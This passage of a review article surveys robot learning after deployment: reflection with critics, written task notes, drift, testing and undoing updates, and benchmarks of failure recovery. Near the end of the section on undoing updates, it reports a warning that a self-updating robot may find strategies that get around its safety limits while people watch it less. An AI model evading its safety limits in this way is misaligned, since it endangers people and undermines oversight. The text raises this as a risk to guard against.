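A score of 80 would have given a reward of 0.6, but a score of 20 gives 2 × 20/100 − 1 = −0.6. The action model then trains to minimise

ℓ = −r log p(a | x),

where p(a | x) is the probability it gives to action a in situation x. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. A score of 50 has no effect. In this example, hindsight reverses the lesson, from using the bottom drawer for bowls to avoiding it.

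### How much the updates help

Hong and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks that took a robot through several rooms. The robot had to fit objects into limited spaces, find the most suitable item, do things in the right order, or combine these. The method's success rate averaged 33.7% across the four kinds of task, compared with 11.2% for Self-Refine, the best of six other methods. In 175 tasks, that would be roughly 60 successes against 20.

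The method's lead shrinks from 22 points to 13 when it is compared with GPT-5, a strong general-purpose model but no longer a leading one. The paper's appendix reports that GPT-5 completed 20.7% of the tasks without any reflection or fine-tuning.

The team also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 33.7% |
| Updates to the inner critic only | 22.2% |
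| Updates to the action model only | 12.2% |
| Scoring of proposals, but no updates | 12.5% |
| Updates, but no scoring of proposals | 11.5% |
| Neither | 10.4% |

Updating the action model alone made almost no difference (12.2% against 12.5%), while updating only the inner critic added almost 10 points. The robot therefore seems to have improved mainly by getting better at rejecting bad actions it had proposed. With the critic updated, updating the action model as well added another 11 points.

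Training on hindsight scores also worked better than training on the outer critic's immediate judgement after every step, which reached only 15.6% and took about four times as much computation. But the step-by-step version also updated more often, and frequent updates on very little data can themselves hurt performance, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from hindsight.

The full method takes about three times as long per step as the same model without reflection. Allowing the model without reflection three times as many steps left its success rate at about 9%, so extra time alone doesn't explain the gain.

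When a real robot arm packed objects into a cupboard, the method placed 44.2% of the objects in some compartment, compared with 20.7% without reflection or updates. It placed only 16.6% in the correct compartment, compared with 7.2% without them. In simulations built from scans of real homes, which the model had never trained on, it completed eight of 41 tasks (19.5%), and the best alternative completed three (7.3%). With so few tasks, the lead is encouraging but far from certain.

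These results depend on feedback that a household robot wouldn't normally have, so the outer critic has to explain failures but not detect them. The simulator reports whether each action worked. On the real arm, a separate check reports whether the object is inside the compartment.

Human raters judged 96% of the critic's critiques in the scanned homes factually correct, and replacing them with critiques written by people raised the success rate there only from 19.5% to 21.9%, a gain of one task. Nobody tested how the critic performs when it has to determine on its own whether the bowl is in the drawer.

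### Writing the lesson down

The alternative is to leave the model frozen and change its input. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) store what a robot learns about each task in a text file called a Task Memory. A general-purpose model, GPT-6.1 Sol in the main tests, reads the file and controls the robot through software tools for grasping, placing and checking what the arm can reach.

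The file covers the role of each object, the order of the steps, how to grip and place things, and lessons from earlier attempts. It describes positions only in relation to objects and their parts. For instance, a note can specify gripping a bowl on the side away from the drawer, but it can't include the bowl's coordinates on the counter. A program rejects any note with such coordinates, since they would be useless once someone moved the bowl.

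The robot prepares the file in a simulator before deployment:

1. The model studies one demonstration and writes the first version.
2. It practises in the same scene as the demonstration and revises the file after each attempt, until three of its last five unaided attempts succeed.
3. It rehearses in new scenes. After a failure, the model edits a copy of the file and tries the scene again. The edit goes into the main file only if a retry succeeds.
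4. When three of its last five first attempts at new scenes succeed, the file is ready and stays fixed during deployment.

The number of edits allowed after a failure falls from four to one as rehearsal goes on, so a late failure can't rewrite notes that have worked in many scenes.

On 50 simulated two-armed tasks, the system succeeded in 83.4% of attempts, compared with 61.7% for the best trained policy. The two were close in ordinary scenes, at 83.6% and 81.5%, but when lighting, textures, table heights and clutter were altered, the trained policy fell to 41.8% while the system stayed at 83.2%. However, a typical attempt took the system more than six minutes, mostly spent waiting for the model.

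In tests on ten of the tasks, the model gained much more from trying things and finding out whether they worked than from watching the demonstration. A file containing only the instruction gave 68.0% success. Adding what the model had learned from the demonstration, before any practice, raised this to 69.0%, and practice after the demonstration raised it to 78.5%.

Practice could also make the notes worse. When the model rehearsed without a demonstration, success was 56.5%, more than 11 points lower than with the instruction alone. On two of the ten tasks, it never produced reliable notes and failed every test. This version also lacked a check that compares the final scene with the demonstrated one, which may explain part of the drop.

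### Whether the notes help in new scenes

Rehearsal happens before deployment. Fang and colleagues also tested whether a robot could keep learning from its deployed attempts. After each batch of attempts, the model read records of what the robot had observed and whether each attempt had succeeded. It then wrote extra guidance for the next batch, which took place in new scenes. In every round, the team ran the same new scenes with and without the guidance:

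| Round | Guidance entries | Net extra successes, all 50 tasks | On the 17 weakest tasks | On the other 33 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | +18 | +18 | 0 |
| 2 | 97 | +7 | +8 | −1 |
| 3 | 112 | +1 | +4 | −3 |

The last column is the difference between the two before it. Each round covers 500 attempts, and the first round's guidance raised success by 3.6 percentage points. Every round is compared with the original notes, so the gains can't be summed across rounds. By the third round, 112 entries of guidance produced one extra success.

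The guidance helped in scenes the model hadn't seen, but only on tasks that were difficult for it. As the guidance grew, it may have interfered with tasks the robot could already do, though a net loss of three successes in 330 attempts could easily be chance. One remedy would be to write guidance only for tasks that are going badly. The experiment tested familiar tasks in new scenes, so it doesn't show whether guidance about bowls helps with cups.

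Fang and colleagues transferred the notes to a real robot with different arms, and it succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts at four tasks. The robot planned each sequence in advance and couldn't change the plan partway through. The test is good evidence that written notes can be transferred between robots, but it doesn't show whether reflection works on a real robot.

*Embodied-Harness* (Fan, Wang et al., 2026) reports much larger gains from a similar idea. Its system uses two frozen copies of GPT-6 Astra, an Actor that controls the robot and a Reflector that reviews each attempt. The Reflector receives the full record and the outcome, classifies the problem as one of five types, such as poor contact or losing track of progress, and writes an instruction to prevent it. After the gripper went to the drawer without the bowl, for example, the Reflector might tell the Actor to check that the bowl has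 risen with the gripper before moving on. The system keeps some lessons for a single task and generalises others for use across tasks.

Over four rounds of reflection, the success rate rose from 59.2% to 82.4% on the same 50 two-armed tasks in altered scenes. It rose from 71.7% to 94.4% on tasks that require the robot to remember something it saw earlier, and from 43.0% to 59.5% on long multi-step tasks.

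Fan and colleagues don't state whether each round used new scenes. If the robot met the same scenes again, some of the improvement could come from notes that apply only to those scenes. Their system also had more room to improve than Fang and colleagues' robot, which had already rehearsed and was succeeding in about 84% of attempts before any guidance. Fang and colleagues' smaller gains are a safer estimate of how much a robot that keeps meeting new scenes will improve.

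*Embodied-Harness* suggests that reflection works better when the diagnosis of what went wrong is based on a record of the attempt, not just a plausible explanation. Success on the long tasks fell from 59.5% to 52.3% when the Reflector no longer had to base its diagnosis on that record.

### Reflection without outside evidence

The Reflector receives the outcome of each attempt, just as Hong and colleagues' critic receives the result of each action. An old objection to reflection without such evidence is that a model that made a mistake through misunderstanding will probably repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its work. The Self-Refine experiments of 2023 supported this objection, since models gained almost nothing from checking their own mathematics until an outside source identified the wrong answers.

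Those models are old, but the problem persists. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of teaching software agents to reflect, all based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The unmodified model scored 11.4% on VitaBench, a set of long tasks that use many software tools. Two note-keeping methods lowered the score, to 6.8% with Reflexion and 7.3% with ExpeL, which looks up lessons from earlier tasks.

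Dong and colleagues argue that because the model that failed also writes the critique, it seldom questions a tool result that looks normal but is wrong. A robot might similarly accept a camera image in which a bowl beside the drawer appears to be inside it. Such critiques can still help. Averaged over five benchmarks, Reflexion scored 44.7%, compared with 40.2% for the unmodified model.

Their own method, Agent-Reflex, trains the model to recover. It builds the training examples in four steps:

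1. Nine different models attempt the same tasks, while the system replaces some tool results with realistic errors.
2. An analyst model compares successful and failed attempts at each task and writes rules for recovering.
3. The model being trained returns to the point of a mistake and continues with the relevant rule in view. A program checks whether it then completes the task.
4. The system keeps only the successful continuations and removes the rule from them, so that the model learns to recover without the hint.

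A further stage of reinforcement learning trains the model to work with faulty tools. The trained model scored 17.5% on VitaBench and 58.6% overall. Agent-R, an earlier method that also trains on corrected attempts, scored only 7.3% on VitaBench when Dong and colleagues reproduced it. Training on corrections can therefore fail as badly as keeping notes, and the choice of corrections probably matters a lot.

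*RetroAgent* (2026) trains an agent to reflect on its own attempts. After each attempt, the agent produces a score, which is added to its ordinary reward, and a written lesson for later attempts. Training the agent's ability to reflect together with its ability to act raised success from 91.7% to 95.6% on ALFWorld's text-based household tasks and from 78.9% to 82.3% on an online shopping test. On Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a badly pushed box can get stuck permanently, success rose from 32.6% to 38.3%, though results there varied by nearly 5 points. Short lessons also worked far better than stored recordings of whole attempts. A method that relied on recordings reached only 17.6% on the shopping test.

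Both studies suggest that models can learn to reflect more usefully than they did in 2023. They show that training can help a model use outside evidence, but both methods still depend on it. A program checks every recovery that Agent-Reflex learns from, and *RetroAgent* still uses the ordinary reward for completing the task.

The evidence used for reflection can be quite simple. In one test, Fang and colleagues withheld the simulator's exact diagnosis of each failure and told their model little more than whether the attempt had succeeded. The resulting notes worked just as well (86.5% against 86.0%). A person could provide almost as much information by pressing a button after each attempt.

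Without the button, a robot has to judge for itself whether it succeeded. Fang and colleagues' robot checked the final scene before declaring a task finished, and in about 28% of its failed attempts it wrongly judged that it had succeeded. If it learned from those judgments, it would record the failures as good examples.

A separate critic would make such mistakes too, especially on tasks where the robot seldom succeeds. A developer who uses a critic to select training data can check a sample before using the data, but a robot that updates itself overnight has no such check unless someone builds one in.

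### Forgetting and drift

Training heavily on a few examples can overwrite what the robot already knows, even if the new lesson is correct. Hong and colleagues update the model on only 10 to 15 judged actions at a time. To limit the overwriting, the system picks some actions the robot hasn't tried, records the inner critic's current assessments of them, and mixes those into the training data.

This discourages sudden changes, but the recorded answers come from the latest version of the critic, not the original. Each update could change the critic slightly, and the next would use that changed version as its reference. Over hundreds of updates, the critic could become very different from the original. An obvious improvement would be to keep a fixed set of answers from the version that the developers tested.

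The updates can also make the model collapse, so that it gives the same answer whatever its input. The method normally changes only a small adapter. In the simulated cupboard task, the best adapter gave a success rate of 60.0% at placing objects, but the model collapsed with an adapter of four times the capacity, and the rate fell to 34.8%. That is lower than both figures the paper gives for a version without updates, 45.2% and 53.0%.

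The method's success also depends on how much the model is fine-tuned before deployment. Without any fine-tuning, the model completed no tasks. But fine-tuning on the same examples three times instead of once cut success after deployment from 33.6% to 16.1%, so a developer can't assume that a better-trained robot will also learn better once it is in use.

A frozen model with notes can't lose abilities in this way, but its notes can be wrong or go out of date. For example, if the robot has noted that a sticky drawer needs a hard pull and someone then oils the runners, it could follow the old note and pull the drawer onto the floor.

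Some forgetting is therefore useful, as Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey of robots that change after deployment. Cameras drift out of alignment, joints wear and people rearrange their kitchens, so a robot that never changes will slowly get worse. They express the balance as a quantity to maximise over the robot's working life:

V = E[Σ γᵗ (Uₜ − ρ₁Dₜ − ρ₂Rₜ)].

Here t counts versions of the robot, and Uₜ is how much useful work version t does. Dₜ is the penalty for changing faster than anyone can verify, and Rₜ is the penalty for losing earlier abilities. The weights ρ₁ and ρ₂ set how much these penalties matter, and γ gives later versions somewhat less weight. Every version must also stay within a set of safe configurations. If ρ₂ is very large, the robot keeps its earlier abilities but doesn't learn to stop pulling the drawer too hard.

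To use the formula in practice, somebody still has to measure D and R. Nguyen and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly a robot adapts, how much it forgets, how badly it performs while it is changing, and how often an update makes it less safe. They found that there is no standard benchmark for this and that existing systems don't explicitly prevent updates from removing abilities that safety depends on, such as stopping when a hand reaches into the drawer.

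### Testing and undoing an update

The natural safeguard is to test each change before the robot uses it, and *Zetta ζ* (Ding, Mi and colleagues, 2026) makes this part of the learning process. The system leaves the base policy frozen and stores lessons as code. Some small programs detect signs of trouble, such as a collision or a lack of progress, and others carry out a recovery. After a batch of attempts, language-model agents group the failures by cause and propose new programs. The system accepts a proposal only if it raises the success rate and works across different attempts. It then tests the accepted programs together on held-out scenes.

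The success rate on LIBERO-Pro was 34.5% at the start and reached 90.8% after several rounds. RoboCasa, another set of simulated household tasks, left less room to improve, and success there went from 73.6% to 93.6%. On one LIBERO-Pro task, putting cream cheese on a bowl, success rose from 5% to 90% overall. It stayed low for several rounds, then jumped when the agents found the right combination of check and recovery. A single accepted lesson can evidently change a robot's behaviour a great deal, which is a good reason to test each one carefully.

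The protection a test gives depends on its design. Fang and colleagues accept an edit if the robot succeeds on a retry, and they allow two retries. Suppose the robot would have succeeded half the time with its old notes. A useless edit then has a 75% chance of passing (1 − 0.5²), because the robot only has to succeed once. Each such edit may do little harm, but together they fill the notes with advice that never helped. Testing the old and new notes several times each in the same scene would filter out more of these edits.

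Rare mistakes are much harder to catch. If an update makes the robot do something dangerous in one attempt in 100, a test of 50 attempts has about a 60% chance of missing it:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60.

It takes about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. A real robot can't do 300 test attempts after every afternoon's work, so frequent updates are only practical if a simulator can do most of the testing. Nguyen and colleagues report that world models, which are learned simulators, are already starting to replace people in checking updates. But a world model trained without examples of a bowl slipping from a wet gripper won't reveal that an update has made such slips more likely.

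Tests will miss some bad updates, so engineers also need a way to undo them. Updates stored as notes are relatively easy to undo. Fang and colleagues save every version of a Task Memory and record which version the robot used in each attempt, so an engineer can trace a run of failures to the edit that preceded it and remove that edit alone. If an update changed the robot's parameters, an engineer can restore a saved copy of them, but this also discards everything the robot has learned since that copy was saved. Keeping each lesson in its own adapter is a compromise, because an engineer can switch off one adapter without changing the others. Nguyen and colleagues see a general move towards such small, reversible additions.

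Someone still has to notice that the robot needs to go back, and successful reflection could make people less likely to notice. Hong and colleagues warn that a robot that updates itself may find strategies that get around its safety limits, and that people may supervise it less closely as it gets better at recovering. A robot that drops the bowl and quickly picks it up again gives its owner little reason to look at the log. Counting recoveries as well as failures would help, because the count would rise if the robot started dropping more bowls, even if every bowl still reached the drawer.

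## Whether recovery carries over to new failures, tasks and scenes

A robot that reliably picks up a bowl it has tipped over beside a drawer might carry that skill over in four ways. It might recover from a different failure, such as a drawer that jams half open, or during a different task, such as loading a dishwasher. It might recover in another kitchen or with another arm. If people staged the failures it practised on, it might also recover from the ones it causes in normal work. A robot can do well at one of these and badly at the rest. For example, it might pick up tipped bowls in any kitchen but have no response to a jammed drawer.

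### Failures that arise in normal work

Most tests of recovery use staged failures. LIBERO-Recover, a benchmark from September 2026, instead uses failures that policies caused themselves. Liu and colleagues ran six policies on 130 simulated household tasks without disturbing anything. A vision-language model identified when each failed attempt went wrong and graded how hard it would be to recover, and people reviewed the grades. This produced 2,178 failure states. In the test, a policy starts from one of these states and has 26 seconds of simulated time to complete the original task.

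The table shows the four levels of difficulty, with a bowl as the example. The last column gives the recovery success rate, which is the share of attempts starting from failure states in which the policy still completes the task. It shows the rates for the worst and best of six policies, each averaged over four sets of tasks.

| Level | Example | Recovery, worst to best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retry the action | The gripper misses the bowl, which stays where it was | 15% to 48% |
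| 2. Adapt the action | The bowl turns slightly, so the robot must grip it from another side | 15% to 26% |
| 3. Restore the object | The bowl tips over and has to be set upright first | 10% to 16% |
| 4. Clear the surroundings | The bowl knocks a bottle in front of the drawer, and the bottle has to go first | 0% to 5% |

The same policies do much better when they start a task normally. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks but recovered from only 23.0% of failure states.

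In the harder cases, the robot often needed to do something that wasn't part of the original task. Two policies that had trained on recoveries still failed in such cases. With one, a bowl stood between the gripper and a wine bottle, and the robot kept reaching for the bottle and pushing into the bowl instead of moving it aside. With the other, a carton of orange juice had fallen on its side, and the robot kept trying to grasp it as though it were upright.

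The exact numbers should be treated with some caution. Seven of the 16 recovery rates for OpenVLA-OFT are identical to those for π0, a different policy, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Liu and colleagues also alter the failures slightly in their tests, moving objects by up to 2 cm and starting half the attempts with the gripper fully closed, regardless of its position at the time of failure.

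Shorter action chunks helped on all four sets of tasks. At 20 actions a second, a robot that carries out 4 actions at a time can respond to a fallen bowl within 0.2 seconds, while one that carries out 32 may take 1.6 seconds. Only the number of actions between decisions changed, so the improvement is fairly clean evidence that slow feedback hurts recovery.

Showing the policy earlier images may also help, but the evidence is weaker. Liu and colleagues report that adding an image of the starting scene raised recovery from 17.8% to 18.9% for GR00T N1.5, a VLA from Nvidia, and to 26.8% for OpenVLA-OFT. But their appendix describes the extra input as the eight images before the current one, and indicates that these versions had also trained on recoveries. If so, they should be compared with versions that had the same training but no extra images, which scored 21.2% for GR00T and 25.4% for OpenVLA-OFT.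 The images would then have lowered GR00T's recovery by 2.3 points and raised OpenVLA-OFT's by 1.4.

### Whether recovery training improves ordinary success

Practising recovery should help a robot complete more ordinary tasks, because some of its attempts go wrong partway. To test this, four people steered the simulated robot out of 413 failure states and recorded 3,184 recoveries. Liu and colleagues added these to the ordinary demonstrations and trained two policies on the combined data. They kept the 413 states out of the final test.

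| Policy | Recovery before | Recovery after | Ordinary success before | Ordinary success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 17.8% | 21.2% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23.0% | 25.4% | 97.1% | 96.6% |

They conclude that recovery skills learned from saved failure states don't transfer well to failures during ordinary work. A lack of room to improve could explain the result for OpenVLA-OFT, which failed in only 2.9% of ordinary attempts, but not for GR00T, which failed in 13.5%.

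The size of the recovery gain can. Suppose a policy gets into trouble in a share q of ordinary attempts and recovers from a share r of those. It then fails overall in a share F = q(1 − r). If training raises the recovery rate to r′, the failure rate becomes

F′ = F · (1 − r′)/(1 − r).

For GR00T, the expected failure rate is 13.5% × 0.788/0.822 ≈ 12.9%. Even if everything it learned about recovery had carried over perfectly, its ordinary success rate would have risen only from 86.5% to about 87.1%. The measured rate was 87.2%. For OpenVLA-OFT, perfect transfer would have added about 0.1 percentage points.

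This calculation assumes that ordinary mishaps are as hard to recover from as the benchmark's failure states. It still shows that the experiment can't distinguish full transfer from none. Even with 500 attempts on each of the four sets of tasks, the standard error of the change in GR00T's ordinary success rate would be about one percentage point, which is larger than the expected gain.

More surprisingly, recovery training improved recovery itself only a little, even though recoveries made up 40% of the training images. Nearly all of GR00T's gain came from two of the four sets of tasks. One possible reason for the small improvement is that training was short and covered only about half of the mixture.

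Corrective training improved ordinary success more in the work by Xiao and colleagues, where π0 trained this way scored 9.2 points higher than a version given an equal amount of extra ordinary data. That version failed in about two-thirds of attempts, so there was far more room for improvement. Recovery training may therefore help most when a robot is still unreliable, and its benefit may be hard to detect in the success rate of a robot that rarely fails.

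### Staged failures as preparation for real ones

The same study tested whether it matters which failures a robot practises on. Xiao and colleagues ran each task 100 times. Whenever a step failed, they measured how far the gripper was from the object, or the object from its target. They then generated new failures with a similar spread of errors. For example, if a robot usually closes its gripper one or two centimetres to the left of the bowl, most of its practice starts from there.

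A comparison set had the same number of practice failures, spread evenly over the same range. π0 averaged 56.6% success on five ordinary tasks after practice on realistic errors and 44.4% after practice on evenly spread errors. For π0-FAST, the averages were 24.6% and 15.8%. Staged failures are therefore more useful when they resemble the policy's own.

The method covers only errors of position and rotation at the moment the gripper opens or closes. It wouldn't generate a failure in which a bowl rolls under the cabinet unless one of those errors happened to cause it.

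Many tests don't measure this kind of transfer. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), for instance, shifts the gripper or an object by a limited amount and tests whether the policy can recover. The same procedure produces the training and test failures, so a good score shows that the robot can handle new examples of a familiar disturbance, but not that it can handle its own mistakes.

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) included both staged and natural failures. Of its 200 test states from the LIBERO tasks, 42 came from ordinary attempts and 127 from attempts in which the researchers added random noise to the arm's movements for the first 150 steps. People steered the robot into the other 31.

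The ranking of policies differed between staged and natural failures, but this may reflect which policies' failures were included. π0.5 scored highest on both kinds of staged failure, with 65.0% after noise and 70.3% after human steering. On natural failures it scored 58.1%, while Cosmos Policy, which is built on a video-generation model, scored 70.5%. But 12 of the 42 natural failures were π0.5's own, and none were Cosmos Policy's. Without those 12, π0.5 scores 69% and Cosmos Policy 62%. Thirty states are too few to settle the ranking, but they give little reason to think that staged failures put the wrong policy first.

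### High success and poor recovery

RoboRecover contains 2,000 failure states, half from LIBERO and half from RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks. To recreate a state, Li and colleagues reset the simulator and replay the recorded actions up to the failure. The policy being tested then takes over, so different policies can start from the same failure, such as a dropped bowl.

The table compares each policy's success from the normal starting scene (initial-state success) with its recovery on the LIBERO tasks. The middle column gives published scores on LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as camera angle, lighting and layout before the robot starts.

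| Policy | Normal start | Changed scene | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | – | 48.00% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.83% | 82.2% | 52.10% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 51.5% | 54.00% |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 85.7% | 64.40% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 78.5% | 46.80% |
| π0 | 85.17% | 53.6% | 37.80% |

UnifoLM had the highest initial-state success rate, 98.83%, but only the fourth-highest recovery rate, 48.00%. Comparing initial-state success alone would favor UnifoLM over π0.5, which recovered much more often.

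Coping with a changed scene also seems to be a different skill from recovery. Fast-WAM had the lowest score in changed scenes but the second-highest recovery rate. The scores for changed scenes come from other studies, which may have used different versions of the policies, so small differences in those scores mean little.

UnifoLM's 48% comes from a filtered set of states, so it doesn't show how often the policy recovers from mishaps in normal use. Li and colleagues tried every candidate state 20 times, five times with each of four policies, and kept it only if between 2 and 18 attempts succeeded. This removed the easiest states, such as a near miss that any policy could retry, and the almost hopeless ones. The filter therefore accounts for some of the drop from 98.83% to 48.00%. The differences between policies that started from the same states are more informative. A person who took control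 in 50 of the LIBERO states completed the task in 82% of them, so most were well within the arm's abilities.

### Recovering from one's own failures

On RoboTwin, Li and colleagues also grouped the failures by the policy that had caused them. Each policy recovered from only 15% to 20% of its own failures, while the best other policy recovered from 58% to 70% of those same failures. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the states, so it is not clear evidence that policies are especially bad at correcting themselves.

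They took states only from attempts in which the source policy had failed, and discarded a state if that policy later got back on track. Suppose a policy recovers 20% of the time in half of all states and 80% of the time in the other half, for an average of 50%. Having seen it fail once in some state, a researcher should think there is an 80% chance that the state is one of its bad ones. Its expected success on another try is then

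0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%.

A different policy with the same average, but whose strengths are unrelated to the first policy's, would still be expected to recover 50% of the time, so it would appear much better than the first even though the two are equally capable.

The difficulty filter can widen this gap. If the source policy fails all five of its trials, the state stays in the benchmark only if the other three policies succeed at least twice in total. The filter therefore removes states where all four policies fail but keeps those where mainly the source policy fails.

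Picking the best alternative after seeing the results widens the gap further. The five other policies averaged between 45% and 56%, depending on which policy's failures they faced, so choosing the best one added about 10 to 22 points.

The result shows that many of these failures were recoverable and that policies have different weaknesses, but not how much worse a policy is at recovering from its own failures than from another policy's. A fairer test would choose states without looking at how the source policy's attempt ended. It would also use one set of trials to choose the best alternative and another to measure its performance.

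### Helping the policy recover

On its own, π0.5 recovered in 64.4% of attempts from the LIBERO failure states. Li and colleagues found training states where π0.5 did badly and another policy did well, and trained a separate controller on the other policy's successes. When this controller took over for 30 steps before π0.5 resumed control, recovery rose to 71.2%.

A simpler method, called reversion, started the attempt 30 steps before the failure point and raised recovery to 74.0%. However, reversion resets the simulator, which puts a dropped bowl back in the gripper. A real robot can't do that by backing up its arm.

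Both methods did better when a monitor triggered them, with recovery rising to 75.5% for the controller and 77.0% for reversion. The monitor is a vision-language model trained to label all images from before the failure point as normal and all later ones as failures. Every test attempt began at the failure point, so a perfect monitor would have triggered immediately and made no difference. The actual monitor probably helped by triggering later, which gave π0.5 a chance to recover by itself and sometimes led to a better moment to step in.

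These tests don't measure how often the monitor would interrupt a good attempt, because every attempt began after a failure. On RoboTwin, a similar monitor wrongly flagged about 13% of the images from before the failure. It checks at every step and acts on a single positive answer, so at that rate it would probably interrupt most normal attempts.

### New kinds of failure

Even failures that look alike can require different skills. Li and colleagues labelled each failure by what had gone wrong and which part of the task the robot had to resume. LingBot-VA, which had the best overall recovery on RoboTwin, recovered from 86% of bad positions when approaching an object but only 22% when placing one. Fast-WAM recovered from 65% of bad positions when placing an object. A robot that can realign its gripper with a bowl may still be unable to straighten the bowl if it is going into a drawer at an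 angle.

Some systems respond only to the kinds of failure they were trained on. *ReCoVLA* (2026) trains a library of small recovery policies in simulation and uses them on a real Fetch robot without further training, but a recovery policy takes over only when a vision-language model recognises a type of failure from the training set. If the robot has practised only with dropped and misplaced objects, a jammed drawer won't trigger a recovery policy.

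In Recova, the system that practises in a digital twin, Liu and colleagues use each new type of failure to guide which skills to develop next. This is a sensible way to run a robot, but it relies on more training instead of carrying existing skills over to new failures, and someone has to be available whenever a new problem appears.

Failure prediction may not carry over reliably either. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examines learned simulators that predict success for actions that would fail. Training on some types of failure partly improved predictions for others, such as a weak grip or an early release. In one test, it made no difference to predictions of failures caused by unsteady contact, and the other test had too few of these failures to be informative. A robot that uses such a model to choose a recovery could still be overconfident about types of failure missing from the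 model's training.

### New objects, scenes and robots

Transfer to new objects and robots looks more promising, at least for small errors of movement. Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *FailSafe*, trained a vision-language model to correct a robot arm directly. They disturbed successful simulated attempts by shifting the hand, rotating it or making it stop, and searched for movements that would still make the attempt succeed. They kept only the movements that worked when replayed. This produced 131,000 examples from three tasks with cubes.

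During a new attempt, the model checks for trouble every 10 steps and moves the arm if it finds any. On three tasks with a sphere or a charger instead of a cube, it raised OpenVLA-OFT's average success from 53.3% to 70.7%. With a type of arm the correcting model had not been trained on, success at stacking cubes rose from 56% to 76%, while the other two tasks were already at 100%. The task policy had been trained on 1,000 demonstrations with the new arm, so only the correction had to transfer. Each task had 25 attempts, so the stacking gain amounts to five more successes and could be due to chance.

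Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their system, FailSafe, corrects movements but not problems with objects. It can nudge a gripper that has stopped beside a bowl, but it doesn't learn what to do about a bowl that has tipped over. When Xiao and colleagues rebuilt the whole FailSafe process on a real two-armed robot, FailSafe raised π0's success by 5.5 points, less than a third of the gain from their own system.

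On real robots, failures to detect or grasp objects can hide the benefit of better recovery. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) tests a recovery policy on six physical tasks under unfamiliar conditions. The policy succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with 12 and 11 for policies trained by two other methods. The paper states that these results don't establish that one method is better. Objects went undetected and grasps failed repeatedly, until the robot lost track of the task or could no longer recover.

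*Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) reports that a planning model did better after practising recovery in simulation than before, both on two other sets of simulated tasks and on a real robot, without further training. On the new simulated tasks, it did only about as well as RoboBrain2.5-8B, a general model for robots, so training in recovery can transfer without giving an advantage over a good general model. Each of these tasks had only 10 trials.

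Examples of people recovering from their own mistakes could make practice data more varied, because fumbling a bowl and catching it by hand is quicker than steering a robot through the same recovery. *EgoRecovery* (2026) uses human recoveries to teach a robot the general aim of a correction, and robot data to teach it how to move. For example, a human hand and a gripper might both need to reach lower on the bowl, but they would move differently to do it. The human examples affect the robot only in states that call for a correction, so they don't interfere with its ordinary work.

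### Recovery by a general-purpose model

The policies in LIBERO-Recover and RoboRecover were trained on the tasks they faced, whereas GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model in AgentRoboCritic, controlled robots without training on the tasks. Du and colleagues tracked what happened after 12,163 of its failed actions across 12 sets of tasks. It later recovered from 57.7% of these failures, and from 38.9% within 10 actions. Of its successful attempts, 49.8% contained at least one failed action.

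These figures look much better than the 23% for OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Recover, but they measure something easier. Du and colleagues count a failed grasp as recovered once the robot is holding the object again, even if it never completes the task. They also count each failed action separately, so a single good grasp after three misses counts as three recoveries.

LIBERO-Recover's measure requires the robot to finish the original task. Based on the success rates Du and colleagues report for each set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra finished the task in about 22% of attempts in which an action had failed. It finished 75.1% of attempts with no failed action, 40.3% with one or two, and 13.3% with three or more. Harder tasks cause more failures and are also harder to finish, so the failures alone don't explain the whole decline.

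GPT-6 Astra also did the grading, and its tendency to miss successes could inflate the recovery rate. If it wrongly marked the gripper as having missed the bowl, the next image, showing the bowl in the air, would look like a recovery. A second reading of 24 failures matched the original verdict on recovery in 21 cases, which is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out an inflated rate.

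Recovery also depended on the type of failure. The model recovered from 68% of incomplete movements and 64% of failed grasps, but from only 36% of alignment errors and 30% of cases in which a tool reached its target but had no effect. More attempts helped little with the last two types, whose recovery rates rose by less than three percentage points after the first 30 actions. The model seems good at detecting when to try again, but much worse at making the small adjustments that precise tasks require.

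On LIBERO-MAX, a version of the LIBERO tasks with changed conditions, GPT-6 Astra recovered from all 273 failures and finished 30 of the 31 attempts that included a failure. More than half of the failures were incomplete movements, which don't create problems such as a bowl lying on its side. The result shows that the model persists well, but not that it would recover as well from the states in LIBERO-Recover.

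GPT-6 Astra is also slow. In a separate comparison, it took a median of 31.9 seconds to make a decision, while π0.5 took 0.11 seconds. A simulator can pause while the model computes a decision, but in a real kitchen, a bowl rolling towards the edge of the counter would fall before the robot could respond.

### Pretraining or practice at recovery

GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that broad pretraining may improve recovery more than practice at recovering does. A model trained on a wide range of text and images may infer that a bottle blocking a drawer has to be moved, even if its training data never showed a robot moving one. A policy trained on a few thousand recoveries might learn only the movements that worked in those cases.

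Tests on a real SO-101, a small low-cost arm, give some support to the idea that broad pretraining helps a policy recover. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports that two pretrained VLAs, π0.5 and Wall-X, recovered from 30.8% and 20.5% of their failures. ACT, a small policy without broad pretraining, recovered from 2 of 31 (6.5%). But SmolVLA, which is also pretrained, recovered from only 3.2%. The policies also failed in different ways, so some may have had failures that were easier to recover from.

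The evidence from RoboRecover is mixed too. π0.5 had the best recovery on the LIBERO tasks, and Li and colleagues suggest that its varied training data and the way it divides tasks into steps may explain this. UnifoLM is also pretrained but did much worse than π0.5, and worse than Fast-WAM, which had no pretraining on robot data. On RoboTwin, π0.5 had the lowest recovery of all six policies, at 32.6%, although it also did worst from a normal start.

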